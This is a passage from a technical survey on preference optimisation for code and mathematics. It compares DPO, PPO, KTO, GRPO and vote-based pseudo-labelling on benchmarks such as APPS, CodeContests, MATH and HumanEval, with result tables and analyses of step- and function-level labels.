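A single program drawn from the unfiltered 1,000 would be correct 0.5 per cent of the time, and a set of ten would include a correct one only about 5 per cent of the time. A model can therefore have a high 10@1k score even though nearly all its programs are wrong. AlphaCode's filter removed about 99 per cent of samples, and for about one problem in ten it removed them all.

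### Iterative DPO and PPO on APPS

Xu and colleagues used PPO and DPO to train Code Llama, a family of open models for code, at sizes of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Both methods used the tests that come with the 5,000 APPS training problems. In PPO, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all of a problem's tests and 0 otherwise. For DPO, the base model generated five programs per problem, and the researchers used the tests to sort them into correct and wrong. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. They call this version iterative DPO because it trains on samples from the model instead of a fixed set of pairs.

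Of the 5,000 test problems, 1,000 are introductory, 3,000 are at job-interview level and 1,000 are from competitions. The table gives the percentage solved at each level, in that order, with five attempts per problem (pass@5).

| Training of Code Llama | 7B | 13B | 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 10.8 / 2.0 / 0.8 | 23.7 / 5.6 / 2.1 | 32.8 / 8.8 / 2.9 |
| SFT | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 |
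| Iterative DPO | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 |
| PPO | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

For the largest model, PPO's advantage over SFT is too big to be chance. PPO solved about 540 interview problems to SFT's 303, and 91 competition problems to SFT's 39. Iterative DPO's deficit against SFT is less certain, because it is only two problems at competition level and less than one percentage point at interview level. The drop on introductory problems is larger, at 4.4 points. At 7 billion parameters, PPO scored slightly below SFT at all three levels, so it gained nothing from the tests. Iterative DPO lost nine points on introductory problems.

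People probably wrote most of the chosen programs in this experiment. The training set has 2,639 introductory problems, 2,000 interview problems and 361 competition problems. If the 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved them at the same rates as the test problems, it would find a correct program for only about a quarter of them in five attempts. For the rest, each pair would contain a human solution and one of the model's failures. The real share of such pairs may be lower, since a model usually does better on problems it has trained on. In each of these pairs, the two programs differ in authorship as well as correctness, and the model can lower the DPO loss by learning either difference.

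### DPO's score of zero on CodeContests

CodeContests is harder, and here the researchers also ran DPO in a single round, using only pairs of correct and incorrect programs submitted by human competitors. The dataset has an average of 281 Python submissions per training problem, 47 per cent of them correct. On the 165 test problems, the 34-billion-parameter model reached a 10@1k of 15.2 per cent (about 25 problems) after SFT, 0.0 per cent (0 problems) after DPO, 3.2 per cent (about 5) after iterative DPO and 22.4 per cent (about 37) after PPO.

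After one pass through the data, the DPO model often produced meaningless fragments of code, and it solved no problems even with a thousand attempts at each. PPO's lead of 12 problems over SFT is less certain than DPO's failure because the test set is so small. PPO had a similar lead on the 117 validation problems (19.7 against 10.3 per cent), but the researchers also used those problems to choose the PPO checkpoint.

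They also compare PPO's 22.4 per cent with AlphaCode's best result of 16.4 per cent, which came from a 41-billion-parameter model and a system that grouped surviving programs by their behaviour on model-written test inputs. This comparison is weak evidence about PPO. The test problems appeared from September 2021, after all of AlphaCode's training data, but Code Llama dates from 2023 and its pretraining data could have included them. With SFT alone, Code Llama already came within two problems of AlphaCode's best score.

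### Three responses and one comparison

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's weakness with the three-response case described earlier. The reference model writes the first two responses equally often and never the third. If the trained model gives the first, which won the only comparison, a probability of a and the second a probability of b, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

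The third response does not appear in this expression. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.59 for a model that writes the preferred response 90 per cent of the time and the rejected one 10 per cent. The loss falls to its minimum of 0 once the model stops writing the rejected response, even if it then writes the third one most of the time.

Under the RLHF objective, a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward. The researchers prove that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it. They then trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover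 from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO kept such responses unlikely.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the counterexample is too extreme. It lets the implied reward be wrong by any amount, and it assumes that the first response always wins, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. But the conclusion holds without these assumptions. If the first response won only 90 per cent of comparisons, the loss would fix the ratio of a to b but still leave the third response's probability unconstrained. Song and colleagues prove more generally, with bounded rewards, that DPO can guarantee a good policy only if the reference model gives every possible response a reasonable probability, a condition called global coverage. Online reinforcement learning needs such coverage only for policies close to the reference model. Global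 coverage is an unrealistic requirement for code, because a language model gives almost every possible program a vanishingly small probability.

Song and colleagues show that when the data contain only mediocre responses, a model that generalises from them can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and raise that of a better response outside the data. In programming, that could be a correct program that nobody submitted. The fragments on CodeContests show that the probability did not move to better responses in that case.

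The theory also doesn't quite match the programming experiments. It compares DPO with PPO using a reward model learned from the same comparisons, but PPO on APPS and CodeContests used the test results directly. These gave it correct information about programs outside the data, which no set of preference pairs can provide.

A further experiment on APPS supports the idea that DPO does worse when the reference model's outputs are further from the preference data. DPO solved 12.8 per cent of problems on average with a 13-billion-parameter SFT model as the reference, but only 0.24 per cent with the pretrained model, whose programs resemble the preference data less. The same change lowered PPO's result only from 15.1 to 13.8 per cent.

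### How much tuning each method received

PPO initially did worse than DPO on APPS. The researchers then made three cumulative changes, and the table shows their effects on the 34-billion-parameter model. The CodeContests percentages appear to come from the 117 validation problems.

| Training | APPS pass@5 (introductory / interview / competition) | CodeContests pass@10 / pass@100 / pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|
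| SFT | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 0.9 / 4.3 / 12.0 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 / 2.4 / 1.1 | 4.3 / 6.0 / 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 / 11.4 / 4.6 | 6.8 / 9.4 / 15.4 |
| + large batches | 42.3 / 14.6 / 7.5 | 5.1 / 12.8 / 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 | 6.8 / 13.7 / 21.4 |

The first change rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread. The second raises the batch size, to 512 in the final settings. Batch size probably matters so much because correct programs are rare. If 2 per cent of samples pass, a batch of 64 contains no correct program about 27 per cent of the time, while a batch of 512 almost always contains several. The third change lets the reference model slowly follow the model being trained, so that the KL penalty doesn't hold PPO too close to its starting point.

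If the researchers had stopped at the first version, they could have reported that PPO damages a code model and that iterative DPO is better. How that version compares with SFT also depends on the number of attempts. On CodeContests, the first version beat SFT with 10 attempts (4.3 against 0.9 per cent) but lost with 1,000 (7.7 against 12.0 per cent).

The researchers did less to improve DPO. They tried several batch sizes and varied β on APPS with the 13-billion-parameter model. DPO's average stayed between 12.0 and 12.6 per cent and PPO's between 13.0 and 15.1, so a poor choice of β does not explain DPO's weaker results. But they used the plain loss, without the likelihood term of Iterative RPO, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the same rate at which the Gemma models' reasoning collapsed in the mathematics experiment. They trained DPO on code for only one pass because performance was already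 deteriorating. It is unclear whether a lower learning rate would have prevented this.

The researchers trained with PPO for 16 passes, drawing new samples throughout, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, five samples have about a 10 per cent chance of including a correct program. Sixteen samples, one per pass, would raise that to 28 per cent even if the model never improved. PPO therefore had more chances to learn from the model's own correct programs on hard problems.

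### Learning from a model's own programs

Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained better results by building pairs only from model samples. They collected problems and tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, and had the model to be trained write eight programs for each problem. They then drew one correct and one wrong program per problem at random, which gave about 3,000 pairs. They used this method on three models of about 7 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. DPO raised all 12 of the models' scores on HumanEval, MBPP and versions of both with many more tests. CodeQwen1.5, for example, rose from 82.9 to 87.8 per cent on HumanEval. SFT on the chosen programs alone lowered nine of the 12 scores, so the gain here depended on the wrong programs.

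This data is on-policy as defined in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), where the term covers responses from the current model or a recent checkpoint. To test whether being on-policy matters, Miao and colleagues swapped two models' preference pairs, so that each model learned from the other's programs.

| Model | Test | Before DPO | Own programs | Other model's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
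| CodeQwen1.5 7B | HumanEval | 82.9 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | MBPP | 78.3 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | HumanEval | 76.8 | 78.7 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | MBPP | 74.3 | 76.5 | 73.5 |

Each model did better when trained on its own programs than on the other's, both on these tests and on the extended versions. DeepSeek-Coder ended below its starting score on MBPP when trained on pairs from CodeQwen, although CodeQwen had higher scores. But the differences are small. CodeQwen's 1.8-point difference on HumanEval amounts to three problems. The swap also left much unchanged, since the models were similar in size and their programs were labelled using the same tests. Off-policy data lowered scores modestly in this comparison, with nothing like the collapse on CodeContests.

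Miao and colleagues prefer DPO to PPO because test-based rewards are coarse. A program with one mistake and a program with ten receive the same reward, whereas DPO's implied reward can differ between them. They did not train with PPO to check this, and one of their two examples undermines the argument. In that example, two incorrect programs are meant to check whether a number is unchanged after its digits are reversed twice. Both return the same value for every input, yet their implied rewards differ by 0.74, so the difference cannot reflect how the programs behave.

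Training on other models' programs is not always harmful. In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 10,000 coding instructions from a pool of 14 models and used GPT-3.5 to rate them for qualities such as readability and efficiency. Training the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama Instruct on this data with SFT and DPO improved its results on HumanEval, even though the preference labels did not come from tests. The SFT may have helped by making the model's own programs more like those in the pairs, which also worked for Xu and colleagues on APPS.

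Human contest submissions can also be useful training data under a different loss. Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode on both correct and incorrect submissions, with the prompt stating which kind each was, and always asked for a correct program when solving new problems. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that can learn from data from any source, and tests it on a mixture of new samples and older data that included human CodeContests solutions. The mixture beat PPO when the model had ten attempts, but PPO was better with one (8.4 against 6.3 per cent). These results make it unlikely that the submissions themselves ruined the DPO model. The more probable cause is how the DPO loss uses pairs that the model would rarely write.

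### A later comparison on code

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, compared DPO with two online methods, GRPO and RLOO, on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct with 7 billion parameters. RLOO compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples for the same problem, without dividing by their spread. The training set had 3,768 problems, some from LeetCode and some synthetic. The aim was to write programs that are fast as well as correct, so the online methods gave each passing program a reward between 1 and 2 depending on its speed. DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs and on pairs of faster and slower ones. The scores are percentages of problems solved in one attempt.

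| Training | EvalPerf | Mercury (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| SFT on the fastest correct programs | 79.2 | 83.2 |
| DPO, half the pairs about speed | 81.9 | 85.5 |
| DPO, all pairs about correctness | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| GRPO | 81.4 | 87.5 |
| RLOO | 82.5 | 89.9 |

DPO improved on SFT here, the reverse of the result on APPS. Trained on preference pairs based only on correctness, it had the best score on EvalPerf and came within about one problem of GRPO on Mercury's 256 problems. The comparison gives DPO an advantage, however, because the online methods were also learning to write fast programs. When the researchers used inputs that distinguished less sharply between fast and slow programs, GRPO's score rose to 90.7 on Mercury and fell to 80.9 on EvalPerf. The best method depends on the benchmark, and neither has the large gap that Xu and colleagues found.

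The models' initial abilities may explain much of the difference. Qwen2.5-Coder already solved over three quarters of the test problems, so it could supply its own correct programs for most pairs. Code Llama solved few of the harder APPS problems even in five attempts. Feng and colleagues argue that the quality of the initial samples limits offline methods. They saw this limit in program speed, because the model's few correct answers to hard problems were often slow. Their final recipe uses DPO to raise correctness, then RLOO. It reached 84.3 on EvalPerf and 90.8 on Mercury, slightly above RLOO alone on both.

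Even with suitable data, DPO is not reliably better than SFT on code. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found SFT ahead on most measures in tasks that included correctness and security. Xu and colleagues showed that well-tuned PPO can greatly improve a large model on hard contest problems. Their experiments do not show that PPO's advantage over DPO comes from the loss, because only PPO received new samples throughout training. When Lanchantin and colleagues gave DPO new samples throughout training on mathematics problems, it performed about as well as GRPO.

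## Checking single steps and single functions

A single mistake counts against a whole response, including its correct parts, so some researchers have labelled smaller units, such as the steps of a mathematics solution or the functions of a program. They can check a function by running it, but someone usually has to read a step in a written argument to check it.

### Finding the first wrong step

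*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to find the least positive integer x for which x + 4609 and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The model worked out that x must leave the same remainder as −2505. In its fourth step, it added 12 × 210 to −2505 and got 30 instead of 15, so it answered 6 instead of 3. The first three steps were correct, and the last two followed correctly from the wrong number.

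Step-DPO puts the problem and the three correct steps in the prompt. It then applies the ordinary DPO loss, with a correct fourth step as the chosen response and the faulty one as the rejected response. If two complete solutions opened with exactly the same text, that text would also cancel out of the DPO loss. But separately sampled solutions soon diverge in wording, so plain DPO usually penalises some correct steps.

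An answer matcher picks out the solutions with wrong final answers. A person or GPT-4 then reads each one from the top and marks the first error. To replace the wrong step with a correct one, the model itself generates several continuations from the last correct step. The researchers keep those that reach the right answer, though a person or GPT-4 may still need to discard some whose first step is unsound.

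Training on about 10,000 such pairs raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's score on MATH from 61.7 to 64.7 per cent and a 7-billion-parameter one's from 54.8 to 55.8. Step-DPO's advantage over plain DPO can be small. In *MDPO* (Lin, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 54.2 on MATH before training, 54.6 after DPO and 55.1 after Step-DPO. The difference between the two methods is about 25 of 5,000 problems.

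MDPO can find a doubtful step without a reader. It cuts a wrong solution after each step, samples several continuations from each cut and checks their final answers. If more continuations fail after a step than before it, MDPO labels that step unreliable. This label is noisy when the samples are few. If half of all continuations fail both before and after a sound step, eight samples at each cut would still show more failures after the step about 40 per cent of the time. MDPO relies on GPT-4 to find and correct the first calculation error. MDPO scored 56.5 on MATH, but it also changed the loss and added problems with harder numbers, so locating errors better may not explain the whole gain.

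Other methods avoid searching for the error. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) starts from a correct solution, cuts it at a chosen step and raises the sampling temperature until the continuation contains an error, so the experimenters know where errors can begin. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains a separate model to score every step. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, have a language model grade the solution as a whole, from 0 to 1. Sound reasoning with a small arithmetic error gets about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed solution gets about 0.2.

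Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to mark each step right or wrong, and added these labels to KTO, which does not need preference pairs. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 63.2 per cent of MATH-500, against 60.6 with KTO on final answers alone, a difference of 13 problems. The researchers also had another model look for errors in the solutions that reached the right answer. The share with an error fell from 27.3 per cent before training to 21.1 with KTO and 19.9 with Step-KTO. Given the number of problems each model solved, these shares amount to roughly 73, 64 and 63 flawed solutions. KTO therefore produced most of the improvement in reasoning without step labels.

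### From steps to functions

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts Step-KTO to programs, replacing the judge with tests, and calls the method STEP-KTODER. The training problems come from APPS and TACO, another collection of programming problems. Each problem has a reference solution.

First, Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter code model, rewrites each reference solution as several functions. The researchers keep the rewritten program only if it still passes the original tests, which leaves 5,018 problems. The model then proposes four to six inputs for each function, including edge cases such as an empty list. The researchers run the reference function on these inputs to get the expected outputs, so the model never has to supply them.

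Next, the researchers delete the bodies of the functions but keep their names, inputs and descriptions. The model to be trained fills in all the bodies, eight times per problem. The original test suite gives each completed program an overall label. To label a single function, the researchers substitute it for the matching function in the reference program and run that function's tests, so an error elsewhere in the model's program cannot affect the label. About 83 per cent of the testable functions had at least one usable test, and those without one received no label.

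For each problem, the training set includes at most one passing and one failing program by the model, with a preference for failing programs that mix right and wrong functions. The Qwen models also trained on the rewritten reference solutions as good examples. The loss for one program adds a KTO term for the whole program to an average of KTO terms for its functions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big(1-\sigma\big(\pm\beta\,(r_i-z)\big)\Big)$$

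Here n is the number of functions, and the sum covers those with a label. The term r_i is the log-ratio between the trained and reference models for the text of function i, and z is KTO's reference point for functions. The sign is plus if the function passes its tests and minus if it fails. The researchers set λ to 1 and β to 0.1. If fewer than two functions have labels, only the first term applies.

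With these settings, the formula initially penalises the correct functions in a failing program as well as the faulty one, although Nechnech and colleagues describe the method as penalising only the faulty one. If one of three functions is wrong, the first term lowers the probability of all three, and the second raises the two correct ones with only a third of that weight. At the start of training, the combined update therefore makes the correct functions less likely, but half as strongly as the wrong one.

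### One or two more tasks

The researchers trained three instruction-tuned code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion. They compared STEP-KTODER with DPO, with KTO on whole programs and with Target-DPO, which uses 59,000 pairs from debugging sessions and concentrates the loss on the text that changed. The table lists the models in that order, with the published rates converted into numbers of tasks solved. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests. The LiveCodeBench set contains the 268 problems added in that benchmark's fourth and fifth releases.

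| Training | HumanEval+ (164) | MBPP+ (378) | BigCodeBench-Hard (148) | LiveCodeBench (268) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 / 131 / 117 | 210 / 234 / 242 | 8 / 15 / 16 | 14 / 27 / 34 |
| DPO | 100 / 133 / 119 | 213 / 238 / 243 | 8 / 17 / 17 | 15 / 30 / 34 |
| Target-DPO | 103 / 132 / 121 | 211 / 238 / 236 | 10 / 16 / 16 | 5 / 30 / 30 |
| KTO | 100 / 137 / 119 | 205 / 236 / 242 | 9 / 17 / 18 | 14 / 31 / 34 |
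| STEP-KTODER | 101 / 137 / 120 | 207 / 238 / 245 | 10 / 19 / 19 | 15 / 34 / 35 |

The paper reports these results mainly as relative improvements over KTO. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the smallest model's pass rate rose from 0.061 to 0.068, a gain of 11.5 per cent, because it solved 10 of the 148 tasks instead of 9. The middle model's 11.3 per cent gain is two extra tasks, and DeepSeek-Coder's 4.9 per cent gain is one. On LiveCodeBench, gains of 7.7, 9.5 and 3.2 per cent amount to one, three and one extra problems. The relative gains look large because the models solve so few of these tasks.

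BigCodeBench-Hard is a subset of BigCodeBench. On the full set, the middle model scored 0.367 with either method. It apparently gained two hard tasks and lost about two easier ones.

However, repeated training makes it less likely that the gain is an accident. The researchers trained the middle model three times with each method, and STEP-KTODER beat KTO every time, by an average of about two tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and four problems on LiveCodeBench. This rules out a single lucky training run, but every run was tested on the same small sets of tasks. On HumanEval+, MBPP+ and the full BigCodeBench, the averages hardly differed.

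### Passing programs with a faulty function

In about 1,400 cases in the middle model's training data, a program passed the original test suite although one of its functions failed the tests for that function. These conflicts seem to matter a lot. When the researchers removed the function labels that conflicted with the overall result, the model solved 17 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard, the same number as with KTO, and 32 on LiveCodeBench.

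Some conflicts show that the original test suite is too weak. One APPS problem asks how many time slots a processor needs if it must wait between two tasks of the same type. The answer can never be smaller than the number of tasks, but one model-written function omitted this condition. With two tasks of type A, one of type B and no waiting time, the usual formula without this condition gives two slots for three tasks. No input in the original suite exposed the error, so the program passed.

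A conflict can also come from an unreasonable function test. The expected output is whatever the reference function returns, even for inputs the rest of the program would never pass to it. If the reference returns 0 for an empty list and the model's function returns nothing, the function is labelled "wrong", even if no complete program ever calls it with an empty list. A model's functions can also fail their tests because the model divided the work between them differently, even though the whole program gives the right result. Checking a sample of the conflicts by hand would show how many are real bugs.

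The function tests can miss errors too. In a TACO problem about matching pairs of shoes, the only surviving test for the main function used an empty input, so the function passed although the program was wrong. To measure such gaps, the researchers made small changes to the reference functions, such as reversing a comparison. The tests caught 25,880 of 27,958 altered versions, or 92.6 per cent.

In failing programs, the labels usually marked the functions that caused the failure. Replacing the functions labelled as wrong with their reference versions repaired 74.9 per cent of the programs tested. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9 per cent, and replacing functions labelled as right repaired 1.2 per cent. The function labels work best when combined with the overall verdict. A model trained on them alone solved about 15 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard, no more than the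 untrained model.

### Labels from a judge

Running tests for every function takes a lot of work, so the researchers also used GPT-5.4 mini to predict, from each function and its tests, whether the function would pass. It correctly identified 94.1 per cent of the failing functions but only 52.2 per cent of the passing ones.

The training data contain about 2.5 passing functions for every failing one. The judge would therefore mark about 61 of every 100 functions as wrong, and 34 of those would be correct. Training on such labels discourages more correct functions than faulty ones.

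With the judge's labels, the middle model solved 14 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard, against 19 with execution labels, 17 with KTO and 15 before any training. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 30 problems, against 34 with execution labels and 31 with KTO. It also did worse on HumanEval+ (134 against 137), though slightly better on MBPP+ (240 against 238). The experiment is good evidence against this judge, but it doesn't show that every judge would fail. Lin and colleagues improved results in mathematics with step labels from a larger model. A judge with the same overall accuracy but a more even error rate might also do less damage.

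### Which differences within a pair matter

These methods assume that a model learns most from being told precisely what is right and wrong. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested how much correctness matters when comparing whole mathematics solutions. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write solutions to 3,500 problems and arranged them into four sets of pairs. In one set, the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong, and in another this was reversed. In the third, both answers were right, and in the fourth, both were wrong.

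DPO on any of the four sets improved an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which scored about 71.1 per cent on mathematics before training. Training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones gave the best score, 73.0, and pairs with two wrong answers gave the worst, 71.9. Even training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones helped a little. Because opposite preferences cannot both teach correctness, part of the gain must come from something the sets share. Lee and colleagues attribute much of it to the quality of the reasoning. They also kept the best checkpoint of each run, which would raise all four scores and may explain some of the gain.

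They then used pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solution and a 3-billion-parameter model the rejected one. A judge, GPT-OSS-120b, rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- use of the facts given in the problem
- overall strategy
- step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before
- accuracy of calculation
- absence of irrelevant text

For each quality, the researchers trained on the pairs with the largest difference in ratings. With 5,000 of these pairs, accuracy on hard mathematics problems stayed within 0.65 points of the 60 per cent achieved with all 16,500. Step coherence was the most consistently useful quality to select by. But 87 per cent of the 1,000 pairs with the largest difference in step coherence were also among the top 1,000 for strategy, so the experiment hardly separates the two. It also did not test 5,000 random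 pairs, which might have done nearly as well as the selected ones.

The capability gap between the two models that wrote the solutions mattered more outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues kept using the 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected solutions and took the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on science questions and LiveCodeBench rose steadily. The average difference in the judge's ratings of step coherence also rose, from 0.96 to about 2 points. The ratings were used only to select or describe pairs, and the stronger model's solution was the chosen one. A mistaken rating could therefore waste a training example, but unlike a wrong label on a function, it could not reverse which solution the model was trained to prefer.

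## Training without reference answers

A language model can write thousands of new problems, but finding their correct answers takes much more work. Several methods therefore build preference pairs from problems that have no stored answer and no tests. Most of them have the model answer each problem many times and use its most frequent answer as the reference answer. This should work if correct solutions tend to reach the same answer while incorrect ones reach many different answers.

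### A vote as the reference answer

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, treat a reference answer as a kind of test. A programming problem has several tests, and a mathematics problem has one, with an empty input and the answer as its expected output. When the expected output is missing, they substitute one produced by a model, which they call pseudo feedback.

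In mathematics, preference pairs can be built without reference answers by sampling 10 or 16 solutions per problem and taking a majority vote on the final answer. A solution that ends in the winning answer can be the chosen response, and one that ends in a different answer can be the rejected response.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to the earlier question about the divisors of 72. Five end in 10, three in 12 (the correct answer), one in 8 and one in 9. The vote makes 10 the label, and pairing each solution that ends in 10 with each of the others gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Fifteen of these are inverted, so they train the model to prefer a wrong solution to a right one. In the other ten, both solutions are wrong. A stored answer would have given 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, all in the right order.

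A unanimous vote is usually the most trustworthy, but it gives no preference pairs, while an even split gives the most. Unless researchers limit the number of pairs per problem, the training data will overrepresent problems on which the model is unsure.

### Votes on the output of programs

Two correct programs seldom have the same text, so Jiao and colleagues vote on the programs' outputs. A language model such as GPT-4o first writes about ten inputs for each problem, which is easier than solving the problem. The model being trained then writes ten programs, and the researchers run each one on every input. They take the most frequent output for each input as the expected output.

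In the earlier APPS problem of counting even substrings, most programs would print the correct output, 6, for the input 1234. For 222, the correct output is also 6 if repeated substrings count separately. But if six of the ten programs count only distinct substrings, they print 3, which becomes the expected output, and a correct program then fails the test.

Because some tests will be wrong, a chosen program doesn't have to pass all of them. In the main DPO settings for code, it has to pass at least half, and its pass rate must be more than 0.6 above that of the rejected program. With only the two tests above, the wrong program would pass both and a correct one would pass half. This gap of 0.5 is too small for them to form a pair with the wrong program as the chosen one.

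### Gains from pseudo feedback

For mathematics, the researchers trained two open models in three stages, first with SFT on solutions by GPT-4o, then on preference pairs labelled using GPT-4o's answers, and finally on pairs labelled using each model's own votes. The table gives the percentage of test questions solved after each stage.

| Stage | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH / GSM8K / College Math | Mathstral-7B: MATH / GSM8K / College Math |
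|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 / 56.7 / 20.1 (with examples in the prompt) | 58.3 / 85.6 / 34.3 |
| SFT | 53.8 / 85.1 / 34.6 | 61.4 / 87.3 / 38.4 |
| GPT-4o's answers as labels | 55.0 / 86.6 / 35.8 | 66.7 / 90.0 / 41.3 |
| The model's own votes as labels | 57.8 / 89.6 / 38.0 (five rounds) | 68.6 / 90.3 / 42.2 (two rounds) |

Mathstral gained 10.3 points on MATH, but only 1.9 of them came in the stage that used its own votes. The votes helped more when used directly after SFT, where one round raised the MATH score from 61.4 to 64.6.

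The preference stages also used partial solutions, which the researchers scored by sampling three continuations of each, much as in MDPO. With GPT-4o's answers as labels, DPO raised Mathstral to 63.0 with whole solutions and 66.7 with partial ones, so the gain in that stage depended on more than the source of the labels.

Training also helped on problems where voting had failed. The SFT version of Mathstral gave a wrong majority answer on 1,580 MATH test questions. Accuracy with a single answer on these questions rose from 19.6 to 26.7 per cent after the preference stages. This selection somewhat favours the later models, because the SFT model's errors on these questions were partly bad luck.

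For code, the starting model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5-Instruct.

| Training | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Pairs from real tests, about 5 per problem | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Pairs from voted tests, about 10 per problem | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| Pairs from voted tests, no more than the real ones | 14.8 | 21.1 |
| Voted tests, with more problems over three rounds | 19.1 | 24.3 |

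Training with voted tests gave slightly better results than training with real ones, although only 62.7 per cent of the voted tests agreed with a reference program. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of voted tests, since more tests catch more faulty programs. The fifth row supports this explanation. When the voted tests were no more numerous than the real ones, the model ended below its SFT score, so each real test was more useful than a voted one. The lead of 0.5 points on APPS is about 25 of 5,000 problems, and the rules for forming pairs also differed. The HumanEval score was erratic over the three rounds, rising from 73.2 to 79.3 and then falling to 73.8.

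### PLUM and DSTC

In *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 was given programming instructions and wrote a reference solution and a few tests for each. If the solution failed the tests, the researchers discarded both. They kept between 42 and 64 per cent of the responses, depending on the collection of instructions. This filter removes tests that contradict the solution, but it can't detect when the solution and the tests share the same misreading of the instruction.

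The model being trained then writes 20 or 50 programs per instruction. A program counts as good if it passes every test and bad otherwise. The researchers never train on GPT-4's solutions, but GPT-4's knowledge still reaches the model through the tests.

With KTO, PLUM raised the average score on HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions for all six models in the main comparison. DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct's HumanEval score, for instance, rose from 75.4 to 81.7. SFT on the same passing programs lowered the average for four of the six, so including the failing programs helped, as it did for Miao and colleagues. On LiveCodeBench, one model's score rose from 14.0 to 25.8, but the other four gained only 0.4 to 2.9 points.

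Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, use no stronger model. The model being trained writes several programs and several tests for each instruction, and the researchers run every program on every test. They then select a pair as follows:

- The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests. It goes with the hardest test it passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
- For the rejected program, they first find the easiest test that at least one program fails. Of the programs that fail it, they take the one that passes the fewest tests overall.

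If nearly every program passes a test, a failure probably reflects a fault in the program rather than the test. The researchers also attach the selected test to each program, so the model trains on both as one response. Running the code confirms that the chosen program passes its attached test and the rejected one fails its own, but not that the chosen program solves the problem.

Liu and colleagues estimated the quality of the pairs using tests written by a 236-billion-parameter model. By those tests, 51.9 per cent of the chosen programs and 16.7 per cent of the rejected ones were correct. In 36.9 per cent of pairs, only the chosen program was correct. It follows that both were correct in 15.0 per cent of pairs. Inverted pairs, in which only the rejected program was correct, were rare at 1.7 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for a simpler baseline by the same calculation. Both programs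 were wrong in the remaining 46.4 per cent, so in most pairs the two did not differ in correctness.

DSTC with DPO raised StarCoder2-15B-Instruct from 72.0 to 74.4 on HumanEval, a gain of four problems, and from 62.2 to 66.5 on HumanEval+. Scores on MBPP and BigCodeBench rose by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Without the selection rule and the attached tests, using self-written tests lowered the HumanEval score, by three problems with plain DPO and by 15 with plain KTO. The evidence for attaching tests is weaker than the evidence for the selection rule. When the researchers stopped attaching them, HumanEval fell back to 72.0, but both MBPP scores rose slightly.

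### Vote margins and logic puzzles

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, also use votes, but they take only one pair per problem. The chosen solution has the most common answer and the rejected one has the least common. For mathematics, they generally require the winning answer to have at least half the votes. Each pair's loss, which combines DPO with the likelihood term of Iterative RPO, has the weight

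$$w=\frac{V(y_w)-V(y_l)}{k}$$

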